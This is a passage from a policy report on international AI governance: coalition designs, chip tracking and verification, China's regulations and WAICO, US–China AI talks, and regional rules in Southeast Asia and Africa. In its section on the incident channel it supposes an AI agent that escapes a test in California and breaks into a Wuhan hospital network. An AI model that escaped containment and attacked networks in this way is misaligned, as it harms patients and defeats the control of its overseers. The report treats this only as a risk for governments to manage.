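Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) welcomes Amodei's support for binding rules but objects to having a closed group of states write them. An engineered virus would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the group. Ryan argues that rules against such dangers need verification wherever the risk is and the consent of the countries that must follow them. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, yet Amodei's essay presents them only as recipients of benefits.

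O'Keefe's design addresses part of this criticism. He wants the countries that would receive benefits to help write the whole agreement from the beginning, and to choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity, training and cash.

Ryan would go further and start a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI. A body with wider membership than any coalition would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. He notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that verification can be very hard, which he sees as a reason to begin early. In 2001, the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work.

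Even if states start early, they may move too slowly. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections about 13 years after its founding, and AI changes greatly in one year. A UN body that could restrict American models would also need the consent of the US government, which rejects global governance of AI.

Nuclear history suggests that small groups can be more effective than Ryan thinks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in the 1970s, when seven countries agreed on conditions for selling nuclear technology. It now has 48 members, including China. But the original seven included the Soviet Union, so the group succeeded as a coalition of suppliers rather than of democracies.

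### How the designs differ

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries instead of companies or models. Inspectors would check whether each country's own regulator enforced minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The plan is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments review each other's controls on money laundering. National regulators would handle direct contact with laboratories, which reduces the risk that foreign inspectors steal the laboratories' secrets.

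O'Keefe asks members to commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits, and stopping outsiders from undermining the rules. Belfield proposes combining national regulation, an international inspectorate, an agreement on chips and a joint project to train frontier models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a network with no formal structure, whose members might recognise each other's safety tests.

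| Design | Members | Duties | Rewards | Penalties | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Democracies first | Test for four dangers, reject AI repression | Chips, trade, joint defence | None specified for members | Adversaries get no chips |
| Belfield | Mainly US allies | Regulate training, track chips, allow monitoring | Advanced chips | Loss of chip imports | No large chip purchases until they comply |
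| O'Keefe | US and allies at the core, open to most states | Regulate, share benefits, limit proliferation | Models, computing capacity, cash | Expulsion | Limits on chips and dangerous models |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Loose network of democracies | No fixed duties | Faster investment, preferential chip access | None specified | Less favourable chip access |
| Trager and colleagues | Any country that qualifies | Meet minimum standards, restrict trade with others | Free trade in AI goods and chips | Loss of certification | Import bans, possible chip controls |

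Belfield's joint project would simplify enforcement by putting the riskiest training in one place. He compares it with private and national projects on seven criteria and ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and receive aircraft while the United States leads. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

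### Following one model through the rules

Suppose Corvin, an imaginary company in a mid-sized European country, has trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations and earns $3 billion a year, 80% of it from other coalition members. The members have adopted the rules that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay. These apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules therefore cover Corvin, but they would not cover a small company that trained an equally dangerous model.

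Corvin tests the model for the four dangers and publishes a summary. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company then reads its full risk report, uses the model and publishes an opinion. In this case, the evaluator finds that Corvin's safeguards do not reliably stop the model from helping a novice make a dangerous virus. Under one of Anthropic's options, the national regulator could ask a court to fine Corvin or ban further releases until the company fixed the problem. In an extreme case, the court could restrict a model already in use.

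Corvin might try to avoid this result by choosing a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. More seriously, the framework requires regular outside reviews but does not clearly require one before each release, so Corvin could start selling the model before an evaluator had seen it. An aircraft maker cannot do that with a new airliner, so the detailed rules are weaker than Amodei's comparison suggests.

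Suppose Corvin is the country's only frontier developer, and a minister tells the regulator to leave it alone. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient towards such national champions. The country itself has then broken the agreement. Another member's safety institute could discover the breach by testing the model Corvin sells. O'Keefe would also use inspectors from a central body, peer reviews among members, and ordinary intelligence work. An employee could also report the problem under the whistleblower protections in Anthropic's framework.

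Members would find it harder to detect a model that Corvin trained in secret. Belfield proposes a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

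Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. An official server sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Diverting a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds to the delay, so the move would be easier to detect than Belfield's estimate of a few microseconds implies.

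These checks reveal where chips are, but not whether a declared data centre is training a dangerous model. To check for that, Belfield suggests sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

Once the members have proof, they must decide how to penalize the country. O'Keefe's main penalty is expulsion, which would cut the country off from frontier chips and software. Most governments would hesitate to expel an ally over one model, so the coalition would need smaller penalties first. Members could stop accepting the country's test results and then ban Corvin's model. A ban on all of Corvin's sales in other member countries would cost the company $2.4 billion a year, compared with a maximum fine of $90 million under the EU's AI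 Act.

A ban on chip sales would take longer to harm the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centres replace their chips every four years. If the country's chips were evenly spread in age, it would lose about a quarter of them in the first year. It would also miss each new generation of chips, and Belfield thinks this would soon leave it unable to compete at the frontier. Neither ban would take the model out of circulation if Corvin had already published its weights.

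Each member might still prefer that others impose the penalty, especially if it bought gas or weapons from Corvin's home country. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, after a period for countries to prepare. A member that kept trading freely with the violator would risk losing its own certificate. Governments normally have to organise to enforce rules, but under this proposal they would have to organise to avoid enforcing them. The threat of losing certification would work on one or two reluctant members, but not if half the coalition refused.

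The minister could also avoid the rules by calling the model a defence project. Exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, because they expect arms control to take longer. Members could narrow this gap by agreeing to test any model that a company also sells to civilians, but purely military models would remain exempt.

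### If the violator is the United States

The United States rejects global governance of AI, so it might never join the coalition. But suppose it did join, and suppose Corvin were Californian and had the American government's protection. Expelling the United States would cut the other members off from their main source of models, cloud services and chip designs. Trager and colleagues' import ban would be almost impossible to use, because it would apply to any American product made with AI.

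The allies could threaten to withhold what they supply. Belfield imagines a rival project with Dutch machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it a poor second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. Other members could more easily ban only Corvin's model, which would hurt the company without ending an alliance. The European Commission already has the legal power to do this.

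Trade disputes show that such pressure can work. In 2003, the United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them and the EU prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American goods. But a powerful country may later disable the court that ruled against it. The United States went on to block new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

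Peer review has had a weaker effect. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the public lists of countries with serious failings. In 2021, Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement.

Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after several governments approved it with digital signatures. These chips could let allies stop a dangerous American run before it started, which no trade penalty can do. But the United States would have to install the chips in its own data centres, and Belfield expects it to keep the final say even in his joint project, where allies could only object or leave. O'Keefe adds that nobody yet knows whether such hardware could withstand a well-resourced adversary, and the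 United States has more resources than any other country in the coalition.

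## Can joint rules work while China is outside them?

Joint rules can work without China against dangers that begin in the members' laboratories. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, the rules can mostly just give members time to prepare. They do very little about an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, or about a crisis in which Beijing or a member government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Reducing those last two risks requires some agreement with Beijing. The United States began negotiating one in 2026, before it had accepted any binding safety rules with its allies.

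### How risky activity moves abroad

Leakage, the movement of risky activity to states that have not adopted the rules, rarely cancels the whole benefit of a rule. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, so the chance of at least one accident is 18%. A coalition's rules halve the risk at each laboratory that stays, but three move outside the coalition and keep their 2% risk. The chance of at least one accident still falls to 12%, compared with 10% if nobody had moved.

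Open-weight models are an exception to this pattern because a single developer can make a dangerous capability available to everyone. If nine developers refuse to publish a model that helps people make a virus and the tenth publishes one, anyone can download it.

The coalition then controls only when dangerous capabilities spread. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so if a closed model first became able to guide a novice through making a virus in January, an open-weight one might match it between May and August. Governments could use those months to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to repair software flaws the closed model found. The estimate is for general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

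A coalition has some power over foreign open-weight models after their release. Its institutes can test them without anyone's permission, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Members can also forbid their cloud companies from hosting a model that fails. Such a ban would not stop a criminal with a private copy. Lawful businesses would obey it and become more dependent on closed American models, which Washington can switch off.

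Foreign data centres are easier to control because they need chips, and the coalition's likely members make nearly all the best ones. The American rule of November 2026 already requires many foreign data centres to identify their end users, but not to check whether those users have tested their models. A coalition could add that requirement for very large training runs. It would keep this leverage until China could export good chips in quantity, which Chinese factories are far from doing.

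Companies can also move. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A rule that depends on where a company is registered encourages such moves. The AI Act instead applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. If the members adopted a rule like that, a developer could avoid it only by giving up customers in their countries. Few commercial laboratories would do so, but the rule would not constrain a developer that gives its model away or works only for its own government.

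### China's own rules

China is outside any coalition of democracies, but its AI companies face substantial regulation. Its internet regulator has written rules for one type of product at a time, rather than one general law like the EU's. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules on synthetic images and audio followed in January 2023, and rules on chatbots and other generative AI that August. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

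These rules are strict about what the Chinese public sees. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment that deals largely with political content. But the 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without an assessment. The rules also do not clearly cover a company that publishes weights for foreigners to download.

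Chinese officials know about the more extreme dangers. The second version of the AI safety framework from the standards committee TC260, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework is voluntary, but China already has companies used to submitting test results and a regulator that can hold back a product. If Beijing wanted to test whether AI models help people make bioweapons, it could probably add the test to its existing process faster than Washington could create a new one.

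Until then, a coalition cannot treat a Chinese approval as evidence that a model is safe in its own sense.

### From the 2023 initiative to WAICO

In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that calls for respect for national sovereignty, an equal right to develop AI, risk-based testing, and human control. Its opposition to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI is aimed at American policy. It also supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations framework.

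China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, together with a 13-point action plan. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. The UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

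Membership had reached 38 by August, and the latest count is the same. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, by the blogger Mchunu (2026), reports that China's Foreign Ministry gave that number in November and said the country's legislature had ratified the agreement. A spokesperson described China as "taking the lead" in ratification, so most other members probably still have to ratify.

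WAICO's powers and funding are much less clear. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI governance bodies and texts from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, its own money, voting rules and a settled list of members. In June, a month before the signing, WAICO scored 1 and the AI Act scored 5. The signing gave WAICO a founding agreement and a list of members, but did not publicly settle who will fund it or how its members will vote on decisions.

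The money Beijing has publicised is China's own. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If WAICO's other 37 members received all of them, each could send about 27 people a year. That would help a small ministry but would be too few to build a national AI workforce. Like Pax Silica, WAICO has so far not regulated AI. The Foreign Ministry's stated priorities are practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South, neither of which requires companies to do any testing.

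### A bid for influence or a forum for excluded states?

One reason to see WAICO as a bid for influence is that China proposed it, hosts it and advertises its benefits. Political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane use the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where states that dislike the existing rules build a new institution to contest them, and Guey and colleagues think this describes WAICO. Officials who train in Shanghai may go home favoring Chinese standards and suppliers, and WAICO's 38 members could become a useful voting bloc for China at the United Nations.

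Guey and colleagues also provide the best evidence that WAICO offers excluded states something new. They scored how strongly each of their 15 cases emphasises certain principles and combined the scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

Each principle counts for 0, 0.5 or 1. WAICO scored +2 and the AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues then compared these scores with how open each body is to new members. Western-led bodies mostly had restricted membership and negative scores, while the African Union's strategy scored +1.5 but is only for Africa. They conclude that no established body had both put development first and opened membership to any sovereign state without a test of political values.

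The gap is narrower than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state, has the top score for attention to the global AI divide, and scores +1 on the index. China's 2023 initiative, which they place in the otherwise empty space beside WAICO, scores +1.5. WAICO's novelty therefore depends partly on treating +1 and +1.5 as different categories. The index also subtracts safety from development, so a body that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards development. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they coded WAICO from its promises because it had no record to code.

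Exclusion does not explain every membership either, since Brazil had already adopted the OECD's AI principles. But Ethiopia and Cuba have no seat in the G7 or the network of safety institutes, whatever China's motives for offering them one elsewhere. The two readings are compatible, because a state can gain influence by giving others a place they lacked. WAICO's voting rules would help show which matters more. If members could adopt a standard that a Chinese company found expensive, WAICO would be more than an instrument of Chinese policy.

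The practical question for the coalition is whether WAICO could ever get countries that Washington and Brussels do not persuade to adopt safety rules. Its founding language includes safety and controllability, so it could adopt common definitions of an AI incident or a shared biological test. Nothing has yet obliged China's own laboratories to accept such a test.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Three meetings between Trump and Xi produced the only direct AI commitments between the United States and China in 2026. The two governments describe these commitments differently, so it matters who confirmed each one.

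Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, but the specialists DigiChina consulted called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

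Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was planned. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race. This explanation is flattering to Beijing, and fear of accidents would explain Washington's interest equally well.

The first conversation under the trade mechanism took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), matches the White House's on the main points. The two governments would hold a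 regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text calls it AI throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one government's description of an agreement does not prove that the other accepted it.

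That caution matters more for the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it "under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on AI, but the ministry named no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

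| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Each side's own meaning of the term |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue, incident channel, work on military crisis communication | US: both will use the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | General support for human control of AI | US: humans take part in military decisions. China: Trump called for cooperation on AI |

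Even the American version is ambiguous. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but then, in remarks quoted by Lawder and Chiacu, he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". A president who orders a bombing campaign would keep the narrower promise even if software then chose a thousand targets that nobody examined. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a more precise agreement in November 2024, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

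It is also unclear whether the two governments held another round of the dialogue in November, as both had said they would. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's account of the meeting does not mention another round. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

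### What the incident channel could do

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued arrangements like the channel because they could stop disputes from escalating. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a hospital network in Wuhan. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and may conclude that the US government ordered it. US officials could use the channel to tell them when the agent escaped, which addresses it used and how to block it.

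Berkowitz noted that the governments have not explained which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to reveal. The listener also has to believe the caller, but a government that had ordered an attack would have reason to claim it was an accident. Technical evidence, such as records of the agent's actions, would make the explanation more credible but might also reveal how an American laboratory works.

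A more basic weakness is that a government can only pass on what it knows. No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to report an incident, and California generally allows 15 days. A warning that arrives after two weeks will not prevent a crisis. Joint rules and a deal with China support each other here. If coalition members required laboratories to report an escaped agent within hours, their governments would have early warnings to send through the channel.

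### Safety work that rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It could share them because they were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI safety research offers similar opportunities.

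A country's joint project with a rival could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets it didn't mean to share, or give the rival a chance to do harm. These dangers are real because safety and capability research overlap. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful.

The researchers considered four areas of work and judged verification and shared protocols easier than evaluations and infrastructure.

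**Verification** means checking a claim someone has already made. If a developer states how much compute it used to train a model, an inspector can confirm or reject the figure without learning how the model works. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what observers could learn by allowing flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector inside a data centre might still notice its security systems, and joint designers of a checking device might hide a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

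**Protocols** are based on what all parties already know, so they reveal little. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a safety framework should contain, or how to protect model weights from theft, all without describing their own defences. The danger is political, because governments and companies use standards to favour their own products.

**Evaluations** are riskier because a good test must draw out everything a model can do. Asking a model to "think step by step" was once a way to get better answers in tests, and developers later built it into their products. A precise test for a dangerous skill also gives developers who want that skill a way to measure their progress. Rivals can work together more safely on tests for bias or false answers.

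**Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software. A cluster of chips that runs safety experiments can also train a better model. General testing software is much less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore already publish theirs.

These are the researchers' judgements rather than experimental results, and they assess the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. They are still useful for reading the official agenda. The incident channel is mainly a protocol, so it belongs to the easier work. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release belongs partly to the harder work. The two governments could start with how to report results and how often to repeat a test, and leave out the techniques that reveal a model's best performance in cyberattacks.

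Researchers could do some of this without their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Three arrangements compared

A coalition could regulate on its own, regulate and also make a narrow deal with China, or wait for rules that apply to everyone. The table covers the case in which the United States joins the coalition, which its present government refuses to do.

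| | Coalition alone | Coalition and a narrow deal | Universal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a member's laboratory | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Accident in a Chinese laboratory | Little effect | Less likely if both sides share precautions | Less likely if inspectors have access |
| Dangerous Chinese open-weight model | Chip controls may delay it | China might also test before publication | Prohibited, if the rules are enforced |
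| Accident mistaken for an attack | Little effect | Less likely | Less likely |
| Who checks | Members' regulators | Members' regulators, plus a few shared methods | An international body |
| Main obstacle | American refusal | Mistrust, and vague promises | Consent of both powers, and time |

A coalition that acts alone doesn't have to wait for China to agree. This approach works best while the coalition's laboratories are well ahead of China's, because the most dangerous abilities then appear first in models covered by the coalition's rules. As Chinese models catch up, members still bear the cost of testing but get less protection from it.

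The United States rejects universal rules outright, though they would close the gaps if every state obeyed them. China supports UN oversight, but that does not show that it would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A text that both countries could sign today would probably require as little of them as the New Delhi declaration did.

A narrow deal needs less trust because it can consist of steps that each side would take for its own benefit. In the earlier example of two states that test and an outsider that does not, the outsider's models cause an expected accident loss of 2 for every state, including the outsider. Suppose a precaution halves those losses but takes 0.5 from the outsider's payoff. The outsider gains 0.5 overall, and each of the others gains 1. Nobody has to threaten a penalty, provided the precaution does not slow the outsider's releases.

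That condition also limits what such a deal can achieve. China would give up little by sharing an incident definition, but it would want something in return for holding back a popular open-weight model for three months, most obviously chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, as China tried to build its own supply. If so, offering older chips will not persuade China to accept much restraint. Better chips might, but they would also help Chinese laboratories catch up.

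The coalition with a narrow deal is still the best of the three options for the next few years, because its parts do not depend on one another. Members can require tests and fast incident reports without China's cooperation, and the United States and China can run a hotline even if there is no coalition. The deal should stay narrow enough to check. For example, if each side promised to report within 24 hours any agent that escapes onto another country's networks, that country could sometimes detect a violation. But neither side could ever prove that the other had broken a promise to keep AI under human control.

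## What do joint rules offer countries that lead neither side?

Joint rules could give poorer and middle-sized countries access to safety tests they cannot afford to run themselves, larger markets for their companies and some influence over a technology they mostly import. So far they have received little of this. Rich governments write most of the agreements that put real duties on AI developers, and the regional agreements that poorer countries help to write contain almost no duties on AI. A few middle powers get better terms by dealing with both Washington and Beijing, but only because they have something both want.

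### What these countries lack

The United States and China together had about 90% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. The other four-fifths of the world's people shared the remaining 10%, much of which was in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. Researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres.

People's use of AI is less unequal. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. The estimate relies on data from Microsoft's own products, so it may miss people who use Chinese chatbots on cheap phones.

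A country can use AI without owning a data centre. It needs reliable electricity and internet access, people who can adapt a model for use in a clinic or tax office, and an affordable model that works in local languages. It needs domestic compute only if it wants to train its own models, keep sensitive records inside its borders or keep using AI after a foreign supplier cuts it off. For most poor countries, training people and providing cheap access to AI would therefore do more for economic development than a national supercomputer.

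Governments also want a say in the rules because their problems differ from those of rich countries. Southeast Asia, for example, has 117 million informal workers. A law that makes employers explain an algorithm's decisions to their staff does not help a motorcycle courier who has no employer.

### How rich countries' rules help and hurt

A poor country can benefit from foreign rules without paying for them. If the European Commission makes a developer stop its model from helping with bioweapons, users in Malawi get the safer model too. The benefit is smaller if testers check the safeguard only in English and it fails in Chichewa. Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes, so few African officials can raise such problems there.

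The benefits of joint rules also depend on who must comply with them. Suppose every healthcare provider must spend $50,000 assessing an AI system before using it. A hospital group with a million patients pays five cents per patient, while a clinic with 5,000 patients pays $10. The developer could instead assess the system once and share the result with both. Poorer countries therefore gain more from rules on developers than from rules on users, at least where the danger is in the model and does not depend on how a clinic uses it.

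Joint rules can also take away options. If rich countries forbid their cloud companies to host a Chinese open-weight model, a start-up in Nairobi that rents servers from one of those companies loses a cheap product, even if its government never agreed to the ban.

Regional rules may suit these countries better. In Diplomatic Courier, Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argues that they can lower compliance costs, create larger and more predictable markets, and help governments and small companies decide where to invest. She gives no figures, but her reasoning is sound. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that about 97% of businesses in Southeast Asia are small or medium-sized, and few of those could follow a different AI law in every country. A common rule would also give small countries more influence over foreign developers. A company would be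 less likely to ignore a request to test its model in Lao if it came from a region of nearly 700 million people than if it came from Laos alone, which has fewer than eight million.

### What regional bodies have put on paper

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) of Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy studied how four intergovernmental bodies approach AI. They examined 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model did a first sort of the material by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the final themes by hand and mapped the links between them.

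All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, work, gender equality and climate, but they often chose different methods. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants training data that reflect African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call such methods functionally equivalent, meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. If they are right, governments can cooperate without passing identical laws, provided each checks that the other's law protects people about as well as its own.

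A 2024 study from the same project covered the United Nations, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, and the project's work on all these bodies draws on 1,041 documents. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, counts nine bodies but names only eight, and compares how four of them approach transparency. APEC relies on human officials to approve AI-assisted decisions, while ASEAN relies on telling people when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 asks its members to follow common principles. Turbov concludes that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. He argues that this agreement should outlast negotiated deals because it comes from shared problems, which remain when governments change or fall out.

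Official documents are good evidence of what governments choose to discuss and when their attention shifts. The ones discussed here are also evidence against the idea that every country is simply picking a side. But they cannot show whether people can contest AI decisions in practice. An African Union strategy may promise understandable explanations, but it does not show whether a woman in Lagos who was refused a loan by an algorithm received an explanation or found an official who could overturn the decision. Budgets, complaints and inspections would be better evidence of that.

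Some of the claims also go beyond the documents. Turbov writes that ASEAN "mandates disclosure", but the Lowy Institute describes ASEAN's approach as voluntary and its enforcement powers as limited. Contrary to the essay's suggestion, the bodies did not reach their priorities independently. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, Indonesia belongs to the G20, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. The similar wording may therefore come from the same officials reusing the same texts.

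*Pragmatic pluralism* also says that the "global majority", with 62% of world output, is refusing to choose between the United States and China. That 62% is APEC's share, and APEC includes both countries, which together produce more than two-thirds of APEC's output.

The study suggests that these governments agree on economic development. None of its ten themes is safety, however, so it gives little reason to expect them to accept common tests for dangerous models.

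Turobov and colleagues suggest that regional bodies can secure compliance through training and help from other members instead of punishment. This could work well where a government wants to follow a rule but has nobody who can audit an algorithm. It would not work on a government that gains by breaking the rule, and that incentive is the main difficulty in a race between frontier developers.

### AI in Southeast Asia's trade agreements

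Trade agreements can turn regional principles into duties because members already expect to lose something if they break such agreements. ASEAN's 11 members signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is legally binding and covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026).

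The governments had not published DEFA's text by the next day, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), so the best evidence about its AI clauses comes from earlier documents. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics" and asked only for ways for regulators to work together. ASEAN (2026) again listed AI as an emerging technology when the talks ended. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, judged that the AI provisions "lack binding obligations" and advised companies to treat them as political commitments. JETRO made that judgement in November 2025, before lawyers had finished the text, but nothing since then suggests that the clauses became stricter. By contrast, Wired-Gov reports that DEFA bans import duties on digital transmissions.

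The agreement's start date is also uncertain. Singapore's trade ministry says it will take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But a Philippine official told BusinessWorld in March that her country would have to ratify it, and JETRO had expected the ratifications to take until late 2027 or 2028.

ASEAN and China signed a similar agreement, an upgrade of their existing trade deal, in October 2025. Its digital chapter, which Enterprise Singapore's *Digital Economy* reproduces, shows what weak AI clauses mean in practice. The table compares three of the chapter's duties.

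| Subject | What a government must do | When others can start a formal dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Cooperate in line with its own laws, and "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe use | As soon as the upgrade takes effect |
| Data transfers | Not stop companies from sending business data abroad, with exceptions | Five years later |
| Digital import duties | Keep its present practice of charging none, unless WTO decisions change | Five years later |

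The AI duty is the first open to challenge, but it is also the hardest to break. If one government never shared anything it learned about AI accidents, a neighbour would have to prove a failure to cooperate, and the accused government could answer that its own policies did not allow it to do more.

Suppose the same government stops a foreign AI company from sending customer data abroad. That would break a clear rule, so after five years the company's home government could take the case to arbitration. If it won and the other side still did not comply, it could withdraw trade benefits, for example by raising tariffs on the other country's goods. But the chapter lets a government restrict data when it considers this necessary for its essential security, and other parties cannot dispute such measures. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are exempt from formal disputes under the whole chapter at least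 until a review, which may begin as late as ten years after the upgrade takes effect.

A violator of the AI clause would therefore lose little more than some goodwill. DEFA will probably work similarly, since the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* predicts that it will rely more on coordination, training and gradual introduction than on formal disputes.

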